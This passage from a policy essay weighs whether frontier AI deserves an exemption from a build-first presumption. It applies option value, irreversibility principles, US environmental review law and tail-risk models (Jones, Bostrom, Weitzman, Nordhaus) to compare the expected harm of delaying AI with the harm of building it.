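Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, disputed how much these exceptions matter, arguing that better prospects of learning usually favour flexibility. They judged a choice by how close it comes to the one that leaves the most freedom in the next period, which need not be the smallest investment. On this measure, they thought, the firm that buys machines is no exception. They accepted two real exceptions but considered them special and probably unimportant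 in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the rule fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another, which fits the savers who respond to better information by spending more.

Which of these cases frontier AI resembles depends on the decision. If the next training run could end in a permanent loss of control, starting it is close to the all-or-nothing choice, and the prospect of better safety research is a reason to wait. But companies and governments also decide how fast to scale up, and that is a matter of degree. A society that expected to get much better at controlling strong models might reasonably scale up somewhat faster in the meantime, as some of Epstein's savers spend more. This would make sense only if no single step could be catastrophic.

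### A principle for irreversible harm, and its price

Sunstein turned the economists' reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, and proposed a separate principle for catastrophic harm. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Any precaution that keeps that choice open will do, so regulators need not spend money on it. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, later described the principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

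Sunstein wrote that the right "irreversibility premium" depends on the details, including the size and nature of the possible loss, and that there is no algorithm for applying the principle. In the worked example, the builder should pay at most 41 to keep the project on hold, on top of the gain lost by waiting.

Empirical estimates of the value of waiting are scarce, and some that the OECD cites differ on how much it matters. A 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified protecting more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75 percent of the average amount respondents would pay. Neither result gives a rate that could be applied to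 AI.

Applying the principle also requires specifying who is waiting and what they are putting off. In climate policy, "wait and learn" used to mean delaying emissions cuts until the science was clearer, but gases kept accumulating in the meantime. The judge Richard Posner defended early cuts as a way of buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later. Similarly, a government that waits to regulate frontier AI while companies train stronger models is not waiting in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Option value favours whichever course keeps more valuable choices open, and delay may itself cause irreversible losses.

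The principle also doesn't support a permanent ban. In the forest model, waiting beats a promise never to clear the land, and in the worked example, never building is worth nothing while waiting is worth 81. Senator Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence permanently therefore needs some other justification. Sunstein mentioned one that might work, "precommitment value", though it is a reason to have less flexibility rather than more. People sometimes gain by restricting their own future choices, as Ulysses did before he heard the Sirens, and a society might do so if it expected interest groups or short-sightedness to distort its later decisions.

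Supporters of building have already encountered this principle in environmental law. Sunstein used it to explain the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects and discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". In a 1989 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, supported early review on the practical ground that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to stop one that has barely started. San Francisco also has a precautionary ordinance for "serious or irreversible damage".

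Some courts went further and presumed that environmental harm was irreparable, so an agency that had botched its review could expect an order to stop work. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms on each side. Sunstein agreed that stopping every such project would be the crudest form of the principle. Keeping a choice open is a weak reason to delay a block of flats if the city could repair most of the damage later, or if another year of study is unlikely to change anyone's decision.

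## Whether the harms of housing and power lines are reversible, local and well understood

Step 1 of the exemption argument assumes that people can correct a mistaken building project, that its harms stay local, and that its risks are familiar. These assumptions roughly hold for a block of flats on an empty lot, but less so for a dam or a highway through a neighbourhood, which the build-first presumption is also supposed to cover.

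| Project | Can people undo the harm? | Does it stay local? | Do people know it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of flats | Usually, unless it replaces something unique | Yes | Yes |
| Power line | Mostly, though habitat recovers slowly | Yes, along the route | Mostly |
| Dam | Partly, at great expense | Along the whole river | The flooded land, yes; the wildlife, less so |
| Highway through a neighbourhood | The road, yes; the community, no | For one road, yes | The route, yes; the effect on residents, poorly |

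### What people can undo

A city can demolish a block of flats, and a power company can take down its towers. Engineers can even remove dams. Gowan and Stephenson (2006), in *The role of ecosystem valuation in environmental decision making*, describe a dispute over two dams on the Elwha River in Washington State. At first, federal agencies, Congress and most mainstream environmental groups thought it heretical to remove a working dam just to restore a river. Within a few years the idea was mainstream, and crews removed both dams between 2011 and 2014. Highways can be removed too. Oakland's Mandela Parkway follows a former route of Interstate 880, as the Congress for the New Urbanism notes, although the old road came down because of an earthquake.

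Removing a structure does not bring back what its builders destroyed to make room for it. Smart Growth America's *Divided by Design* reports that urban renewal destroyed 99 percent of the buildings in the Southwest quadrant of Washington, DC. One highway in the city, I-395/695, displaced at least 4,700 people in 1960 and eliminated at least 1,400 homes. Across the country, interstate highways displaced more than 475,000 households, or over a million people, between 1957 and 1977, according to federal figures reported by NBC Washington. If the government tore up those roads today, it would recover the land and could compensate the people it displaced, but it could not restore their neighbourhoods, because the residents and shopkeepers scattered decades ago.

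Extinction is the clearest case of permanent harm. Sunstein wrote that a lost species is probably lost forever. Any of the four projects could cause an extinction if it destroyed the last habitat of a species. A dam is the most likely to do so, because it both floods a valley and blocks a river.

Whether people can remove a structure is therefore a poor guide to whether they can undo its harm. The harm from most blocks of flats is still reversible, because they displace few people and replace nothing rare. A highway through a crowded neighbourhood does harm that people can't undo and that is too large to call trivial.

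### How far the harm spreads

A block of flats mostly harms its neighbours, and a power line mostly harms the land along its route. The harm from a dam reaches further. Salmon and other fish that swim up from the sea to breed can't easily pass a high dam, so people far from the reservoir may lose their catch. But even a large dam affects only one river system.

Local harms can also add up. In a history of environmental economics, the economist Spencer Banzhaf quotes the forester and ecologist Aldo Leopold, who imagined a neighbourhood where children played ball on six vacant lots. Leopold wrote that building houses on the first five might count as development, but building on the last would be stupidity. The sixth house does more harm than the others only because the other lots are already gone, so an official who judges each house alone could approve all six.

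Each stretch of road in the national interstate programme harmed one district. An engineer could have defended many of these stretches separately, but together they displaced as many people as live in a large city.

### How well anyone knew

People have been building all four kinds of project for a long time, but some of the records are surprisingly poor. According to the Baker Institute's *Houston's Freeways*, neither the city nor the state has a complete list of the buildings that highways replaced in Houston, so its researchers had to reconstruct one from archives. Records of more recent projects also have gaps. The Los Angeles Times' *How we reported the story on highway displacements* (2021) counted more than 82,000 households displaced by road projects since 1991, which is an undercount because many states failed to report their figures consistently.

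Experts also missed whole categories of harm, even from dams, which people had been building for a very long time. In 1958, the economists John Krutilla and Otto Eckstein published a study of river projects that was among the most advanced cost-benefit work of its time. It covered electricity, flood control and navigation but treated the beauty of wilderness, one of the main losses, as outside economics. Krutilla later regretted this, according to Banzhaf.

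These are serious failures, but they differ from the ignorance that supporters of the exemption attribute to frontier AI. In both cases people misjudged or ignored a loss whose outer limit they could have seen on a map. Houston's planners may have lost their records, but they could have counted the houses along a route before demolishing them. Krutilla and Eckstein knew which canyon the water would cover, although they did not put a value on it.

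### Hells Canyon and the first vetoes

Concern about permanent loss was one of the original reasons for environmental review, though critics of vetocracy sometimes treat review as procedure for its own sake. The economics of option value grew out of the same disputes. The most important was over Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon.

A power company had already won approval for three dams in the area when rival developers, including the Interior Department, proposed another one downstream. The Federal Power Commission chose a private consortium, and the department sued, partly because it thought its own plan would do more to protect fish. In 1967, the Supreme Court sent the case back by six votes to two and told the commission to consider whether anyone should build a dam there at all. Banzhaf writes that preservationists now had a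 say for the first time in the bureaucratic fights over rivers.

Krutilla testified when the commission took up the case again. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) then set out the economics in full in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*. They argued that a dam's benefits shrink over time because new technology makes other sources of electricity cheaper, while the benefits of a wild canyon grow because a larger and richer population wants to visit it and nobody can manufacture a substitute.

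In a simplified version, a dam brings net benefits of 100 in its first year, falling by 1 percent a year, while the untouched canyon brings 60, rising by 4 percent a year. With future benefits discounted at 9 percent a year, the dam is worth 100 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 1,000, over all future years, and the canyon is worth 60 / (0.09 − 0.04), or 1,200. The dam brings larger yearly benefits for about the first ten years, but keeping the canyon is better overall.

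If people could restore Hells Canyon for free, they would build a dam there, use it for ten years and then remove it. Fisher and colleagues wrote that if development were reversible, "much of the conflict between preservation and development would vanish". They thought it was not, and concluded that a developer should sometimes hold back even when a project's current benefits exceed its current costs. In their simulations, preserving the canyon was the better choice if it was worth at least $52,000 to $147,000 in the first year, depending on the assumptions. The best estimates of its value for recreation alone were several times higher, and Banzhaf describes the amount needed as a "fraction" of them.

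The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, applied a similar concern to federal decisions generally. It requires an agency's statement on a major project to cover any irreversible commitments of resources. Congress narrowed this in 2023 to commitments of "Federal resources", as the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* show. The agency only has to report a permanent loss and may still go ahead with the project.

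Judges soon applied the clause to technology as well as construction. In 1973, a federal appeals court considered a government programme to develop a new kind of nuclear reactor. It reasoned that once the government had irretrievably committed resources to developing a technology, the balance of costs and benefits would shift in favour of using it. A review that began only when someone applied to build a reactor could therefore come too late.

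### What the Supreme Court changed in 2025

The duty to write an environmental report let opponents block projects, because they could sue over what the report left out. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway board held six public meetings, wrote more than 3,600 pages on the environmental effects and approved the line in December 2021. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not fully analysed the extra oil drilling in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

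The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion made three changes to how courts should handle such cases:

- Judges must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how much to study and in how much detail.
- An agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as oil wells, even if the project under review makes them more likely.
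- A flawed report does not by itself justify cancelling a project, unless a better one might have led the agency to refuse.

An agency still has to consider distant effects of the project itself, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject the railway because of the oil it would carry.

Lawyers disagree about how much this will speed up building. According to the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court had never ruled for the challengers in a case under this law, and the main change is its firm rebuke to lower courts. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, warn that agencies may use the ruling to cut reviews and public consultation too far, which could lead to more lawsuits and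 delay. The decision does not directly affect state and city rules, so a San Francisco developer who needs only local permits will wait as long as before.

The ruling matters for the exemption argument because it makes the single project the unit of review. That fits the claim that building projects do local harm, but partly because it leaves out other harm. Kavanaugh assumed that other agencies would review the wells and refineries. Kranz and Perls object that he gave no evidence for this, and that some of those projects may be exempt from review.

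They also doubt courts will still require agencies to study cumulative effects, the combined harm of many projects. White House rules had required this for most of the time since 1978, but the Trump administration withdrew them in February 2025 and advised agencies to avoid the concept. An official reviewing the sixth house on Leopold's street could then more easily ignore the other five.

### When stopping a project does the lasting harm

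Kavanaugh noted that opponents have used the same law against wind farms, solar farms and geothermal wells. Delaying these projects can add to climate change, which is global and practically irreversible, so in these cases irreversibility is a reason to build.

The SunZia line, for example, crosses the San Pedro River Valley, a scenic area east of Tucson, Arizona, to carry power from 3,500 megawatts of wind turbines, according to the Arizona Daily Star. If the turbines average 35 percent of their maximum output and replace gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, each year of delay adds about 4.3 million tonnes to the atmosphere. The figure would be lower if buyers found other clean power in the meantime, and higher if they used coal.

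That is about one ten-thousandth of the world's annual emissions, so blocking one line does very little to the climate. The harm comes from blocking many lines, as the interstates' harm came from many roads. It is also easy to overlook, because nobody can point to the damage done by one missing wind farm, while the people who would protest about a line can see the valley.

Fisher and colleagues explicitly left pollution out of their paper on Hells Canyon. They measured a dam's benefit by how much cheaper its electricity was than the best alternative, so they did not count the emissions from a fossil-fuel plant that might run in its place. Counting them would have raised the dam's value, though it might not have changed their conclusion.

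American law has recognised for some time that inaction can do permanent damage. Even the courts that used to presume environmental harm was irreparable made an exception when stopping a project would itself cause such harm. For example, closing a logging road could prevent crews from removing diseased trees and let an infection spread through the forest. Since 2023, the environmental impact statement for a federal project has had to cover the environmental damage that not going ahead would cause.

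Sunstein uses the phrase "irreversibilities, not irreversibility" for situations where both acting and not acting can cause permanent losses. A power line might permanently damage a valley, while leaving it unbuilt would add to warming that threatens species elsewhere. Even the money spent on cutting emissions cannot be fully recovered. Deciding what to do therefore requires comparing the size and likelihood of the losses on each side, as well as knowing whether they are permanent.

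But the climate argument supports building clean power, not building in general. The Uinta Basin railway would make it easier to produce and burn oil, so the same reasoning counts against it. A presumption that treats the railway and SunZia alike can't be justified on climate grounds.

### A limit on what one project can destroy

Step 1 is false if it means that building projects do only reversible, local and familiar harm. A weaker version still holds. Most projects have a limit on how much harm they can do, and a reviewer can estimate that limit before work starts. In the terms used earlier, *L* may include permanent losses, but it is bounded. I-395/695 did lasting damage to thousands of people in Washington, but it could not have done the same to everyone in the country.

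When the harm from a mistake is limited, other people can also learn from it. The Los Angeles Times' *Freeways force out residents in communities of color — again* reports that the country is much less willing to build new urban interstates than it once was, and that many officials have tried to limit the harm. But more than a million people had lost their homes by then, and highway widenings still displace residents, so a harm can be limited and still be unacceptable to the people it affects.

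The weaker version fits Rinehart's proposal to exempt classes of minor projects from detailed review. Most flats would qualify, but a dam in a unique canyon or a highway that displaces thousands of people would not. Officials could judge those projects individually without giving every neighbour a veto.

Judging projects one by one works badly when the harm comes mainly from their combined effect. A legislature that funds a national road network should estimate how many people the whole network will displace. Emissions also need a rule that covers many projects at once, such as a carbon price, because a single project's emissions are nearly always too small to determine whether it should go ahead.

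Supporters of the exemption have to show that a mistake with frontier AI could do far more damage than any single building project, and that nobody can set a credible limit on that damage in advance. The possibility of permanent harm isn't enough to distinguish AI from construction, since demolishing a neighbourhood is permanent too.

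## What catastrophic tail risk adds to the argument

The size of a loss doesn't determine whether it is permanent. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but trivial, while American share prices fell 23 percent on October 19, 1987, and recovered within about two years. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) lists that crash among the momentous tail events of modern history, along with the bombing of Hiroshima.

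The permanence of a loss is a reason to wait for more information before risking it. But if people can't learn about AI's dangers without building it, the case for holding back has to rest on the size of the loss.

### Tails and ruin

Tail risk is a small probability of a very large loss. The "tail" is the far end of a graph showing how likely each outcome is. Adult height has a thin tail, since many people are 10 percent taller than average but nobody is three times as tall. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the economist Martin Weitzman calls a tail fat if probability falls towards zero more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme.

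Suppose a disaster killing about 1,000 people happens once a century on average, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster five times rarer. A disaster killing a billion people would then happen about once in 1.6 million years. It would add 640 deaths a year to the long-run average, compared with 10 from the thousand-death disasters. An analyst who ignored disasters rarer than once in 10,000 years would miss more than nine-tenths of the expected deaths.

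In *Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2012) explains that fat tails are common in systems with feedback. If a microphone is already picking up its own loudspeaker, turning the volume down slightly makes little difference, but turning it up slightly can produce a shriek. Recursive self-improvement would be feedback of this kind, because better AI would speed up the research that improves it. That is a reason to suspect that frontier AI has a fat tail, though it doesn't show how fat the tail is.

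Ruin is a loss that ends all later chances. For example, gamblers might repeatedly stake everything they have on a bet with a 99 percent chance of a 10 percent gain and a 1 percent chance of losing it all. The average stake grows by 8.9 percent a round, so after 100 rounds the average over many gamblers is about 5,000 times what they started with, but 63 percent of them have nothing. After 500 rounds more than 99 percent have nothing, and the average stays high only because the few who remain have enormous fortunes.

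A bank with thousands of independent borrowers can rely on averages, because those who repay cover the losses from those who default. A city that permits hundreds of blocks of flats can do much the same. Human extinction can't be offset in this way, because there is only one humanity. If each new generation of frontier models carried a 1 percent chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 69 generations, however beneficial the models were otherwise.

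A regulator can still use expected values for a single decision, provided the loss includes everything that ruin would end. But a regulator who approves each step because a 1 percent risk is small, without ever adding up the risks, makes a mistake like that of an official who might approve all six houses on Leopold's street one at a time.

### Weighing lives against lives

The most direct argument from tail risk to precaution compares expected values. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of 82 million lives, more than the number who die from all causes in a year.

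The best objection is that AI may also save lives. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts the number of deaths in 2025 at 63 million. Someone who expects AI to cure disease and ageing can count such deaths as a harm of delay, as the AI researcher Matthew Barnett does in his case for acceleration.

Suppose faster AI would prevent every death. A year's delay would then result in about 60 million deaths, or 0.73 percent of everyone alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points. Using the unrounded number of deaths gives 0.77. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.07 points.

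This is the earlier rule for waiting, *d* × *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, with *L* set at 8.2 billion lives and *c* at 60 million. Under this rule, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay gets smaller as AI becomes more dangerous, because the year's deaths count against delay only if the AI would have worked. If the chance of extinction is 20 percent, a year's delay has to lower it by only about 0.6 percentage points.

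Counting years of life can lower the break-even, since many of the people who die in any year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even would be about 0.18 percentage points. If AI could make everyone young again, the break-even would return to about 0.73, because an old person who died during the delay would lose as much as anyone else.

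If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay has to remove at least 0.73 of a percentage point of risk to break even, so someone who puts the total risk at half a point can't accept it. Others think delay could remove far more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. In the main scenario, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research stretches it to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4 percent. Each year of delay therefore removes roughly 17 points of risk, more than twenty times the break-even.

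Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and does not offer these numbers as estimates. The result also depends on safety research progressing over time. Without that progress, slowing down can increase the danger in the model, because people live alongside a risky system for longer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts only existing people. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any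 risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent cutoff comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, so it doesn't count against a delay of a few years. That comparison also counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people value each year 3 percent less than the one before, the cutoff falls to about 44 percent.

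Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. If the initial risk is low, launching as soon as possible is usually best in his model. At higher risks, the best delay is typically a few years, though it can be much longer if the danger is very high and progress is slow. He also expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system. In many cases, he therefore favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full release. Some precaution is often worthwhile even on a view that ignores future generations and assumes spectacular medical benefits.

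### Counting people who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all later births. Ritchie and Mathieu count 132 million births in 2025. If births continued at that rate for a century, extinction would prevent about 13 billion births and kill 8.2 billion people. A year's delay would still lead to only 60 million deaths, because later generations would get the cures anyway. The break-even reduction in extinction risk would therefore fall from 0.73 percentage points to 0.28.

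Bostrom (2003) considered a much larger future, in which people settle other stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay lasts years or decades. He concluded that, for someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

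This calculation treats failing to create a happy person as a loss of the same kind as a death, which many people would reject. It also relies on a guess about the very distant future. The break-even of 0.28 doesn't depend on such a guess, but it gives the next few generations the same weight as people alive today.

### The risk Jones's model accepts

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI makes people about 10 percent richer and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. By standard estimates, a year of an American's life is worth around $250,000, or about six times average annual consumption per person. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as the value of a year of life, divided by annual consumption, is less than the growth rate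 divided by the risk, which is 10.

The ratio rises as people get richer, so at some point society should stop. The stopping point depends on relative risk aversion, the measure from Epstein's savings model, which here describes how quickly extra money loses its value. If relative risk aversion is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one in three risk of extinction. If it is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, at a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly danger is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never start in either case.

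Jones also modelled a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently improves growth. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Relative risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10%, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
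| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Unlimited wealth adds little in the lower rows because wellbeing has a ceiling there. With risk aversion at 2, a year of life today scores 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. For a society that would otherwise stay at 6 forever, reaching 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. Ordinary growth would take people part of the way anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

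Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model. To an individual, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are both deaths, so a large enough cut in cancer deaths can compensate for some risk of catastrophe. Whether the cutoff is 2 percent or 27 percent therefore depends mostly on whether AI would extend lives. Economic growth alone is a weak argument for taking the risk.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. With unlimited wealth and risk aversion at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't extend lives, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate. The second result differs from Bostrom's conclusion that concern for the future favours safety because Jones compares using AI with never using it. Never using it would deny longer lives to every later generation, not just to the people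 who die during a delay.

The 91 percent also depends on Jones holding the birth rate constant, so that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In another example, with a fixed number of births each year, he found that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

Jones left out safety research and noted that it may be best to delay AI until the risk stops falling. He also treated a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and on their view the acceptable risk would be lower.

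### Weitzman's fat tails and Nordhaus's reply

Weitzman's argument for precaution starts from the fact that extreme events are too rare for anyone to have enough data to tell how quickly the tail thins out. An analyst who admits this has to average over several possible tails, including fat ones, and the average is itself fat, which can happen even if the true tail is thin.

He used climate change as his example. He averaged 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and got roughly a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for the greenhouse gases that warming could release from thawing soils, he raised these temperatures to 10°C and 20°C. He called the numbers "wildly-uncertain" and thought this uncertainty was part of the economic problem.

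Weitzman then combined the fat tail with the standard assumption that a given loss hurts more the poorer people already are, and that this harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. As outcomes get worse, the harm can then grow faster than the probability shrinks. In that case the expected loss is infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot give an answer. Weitzman called this the Dismal Theorem.

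Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs special conditions, because a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. In his simplified version, the probability of ending up near a very low level of consumption *c* is proportional to *c* raised to the power *k*, so a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite whenever *k* + 2 is greater than *α*, where *α* is relative risk aversion. It is finite with *k* at 1.5 and *α* at 2.5, but infinite with *k* at 1 and *α* at 3.5.

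He also thought that the assumption about wellbeing had absurd results. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies put a finite value on survival, as they do on an individual life. Jones does this in his model by setting the value of death at zero, which is why some risk of extinction is acceptable in it. Weitzman also capped the loss, using something like a price for the survival of civilisation. The right policy then depends heavily on that price, which he presumed was very large.

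Nordhaus also examined past collapses in consumption and found that the tail of their distribution was not fat enough to fit the theorem well. He added that the theorem includes no policies. If nobody could deflect the very largest asteroids, the harm they might do would be no reason to spend money on deflection.

The infinite loss is therefore a poor basis for AI policy, but much of Weitzman's warning holds without it. Nordhaus agreed that tail events are sometimes extremely important, and gave the example of a building code that keeps houses 100 metres from a fault line, based on a once-a-century earthquake. Officials can ignore rarer earthquakes if planning for them barely changes that distance, but not if the distance keeps growing. Officials who tested frontier AI only for its most likely failures wouldn't know whether they could ignore the rarer ones.

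Weitzman argued that analysts who leave out the tail bear the burden of explaining why it doesn't matter, though Nordhaus thought this needed qualifying. Applied to the build-first presumption, this burden is much lighter than requiring developers to prove that AI is safe. An analyst could meet it by considering the catastrophe and finding that its expected cost is small.

### Choosing by the worst case

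When nobody can estimate the probabilities, a regulator could choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues for precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, and gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. The third reason is the distinction between risk, where analysts know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't.

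Failing to appreciate a loss and putting off a precaution are both departures from expected value, so a regulator could correct them by calculating expected value properly. Only uncertainty gives a separate reason to focus on the worst case.

The main objection to comparing worst outcomes is that every option may have a terrible one. Restricting frontier AI might leave people without a vaccine against an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If extinction is the worst outcome of both building and holding back, the comparison can't show which to choose. Sunstein accepted a similar limit, noting that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

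Farber's "α-precautionary principle" avoids part of this difficulty by considering the best case as well. The regulator identifies the best and worst cases that are plausible enough to take seriously, then gives the worst a weight of *α* and the best a weight of 1 − *α*. (This *α* is unrelated to the one in Nordhaus's formula.) Suppose building a technology has an average value of −500 under a pessimistic model and 100 under an optimistic one, and not building has a value of 0. The principle then favours building only if *α* is below one-sixth. If the optimistic value is 5,000 instead, the principle favours building unless *α* is above ten-elevenths.

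Farber found that his rule called for strong precaution on climate change and less on nanotechnology. Applied to frontier AI, it could support either side, because the best case is also extraordinary. The rule's *α* measures how pessimistic the decision-maker wants to be, so no experiment can reveal the right value. Officials also still have to judge probability when they decide which cases are plausible, although the rule makes that judgement easier for the public to see and challenge.

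### Unreliable probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no past cases to count and no tested theory from which to calculate the risk, so their numbers are mostly personal judgement. A good record on other questions doesn't help much. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction next year at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, a year of survival will hardly show which was right. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk is negligible.

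*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is more basic, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI, so analysts don't know which events need probabilities. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it damages the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it.

Carpenter and colleagues still think analysts can improve their estimates. They want teams to write detailed scenarios about AI, and separate underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. They expect this to reduce overreaction as well as complacency, since a frightening idea can look less likely once someone has to explain how it would happen. The scenarios would be as detailed as one from the American terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb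 that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

Unreliable estimates, like Cowen's agnosticism about AI, support step 2 of the exemption argument, so they don't restore the presumption in favour of building. Their unreliability is a bigger problem for the asymmetry premise, because someone who wants to restrict AI has to claim that the expected loss from building is larger than the expected loss from holding back.

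That claim doesn't depend on an exact probability. American agencies commonly value a life at $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $86,000 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). The same source quotes Jones as saying that even a 1 percent probability justifies "economically large and meaningful" action.

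Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, ran 10 million simulations with extinction risks from zero to 2 percent and widely varying assumptions about how well safety spending works. When only people alive today were counted, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. But it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was too small or the spending achieved too little.

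The simulations show that policymakers can act despite a lot of uncertainty about the risk, but they don't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who could reject the range of risks the simulations assume. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, the optimal spending in Jones's model is zero, so decision-makers still need a defensible rough estimate of the risk. His result also supports paying for safety work more directly than it supports restricting AI, since restrictions have drawbacks that his model of spending leaves out.

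Expected value also gives unreliable guidance when a tiny probability is attached to a vast loss. If Bostrom's cosmic future counts in full, reducing extinction risk by a ten-billionth of a percentage point would justify more than eight hours of delay for the whole world. Anyone who can describe a barely possible route to extinction could then demand large sacrifices to block it. Nordhaus's asteroid example shows the same problem without counting future generations.

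If the loss is capped at a finite value, the expected loss shrinks along with the probability. With *L* set at the 8.2 billion people now alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of about eight lives, which would not justify stopping a valuable technology. At such low probabilities, nobody can say whether restricting AI would raise or lower the overall chance of extinction, since AI might help to stop a pandemic or deflect an asteroid. A 1 percent risk is ten million times larger than a one-in-a-billion risk. Jones cites a survey in which the median expert put the risk from AI at 5 percent, and anyone who accepts a figure like that can make the case for precaution without relying on tiny probabilities.

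## Whether frontier AI's risks are global, irreversible and poorly understood

Step 2 of the exemption argument holds only if frontier AI's risks, unlike those of most building projects, are global, irreversible and poorly understood. By late 2026 the argument's supporters could cite real incidents as well as forecasts, although none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe.

### What a developer can take back

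A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet, so the developer can withdraw it. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when the federal order over foreign users led it to take down Fable 5. Withdrawing a model is easier than demolishing a block of flats, but it doesn't undo anything people have already done with the model, and a company will do it only once somebody has noticed a problem.

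Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone can copy the weights, so the developer can't take them back. Publication is therefore irreversible, though this hardly matters if the model is weak.

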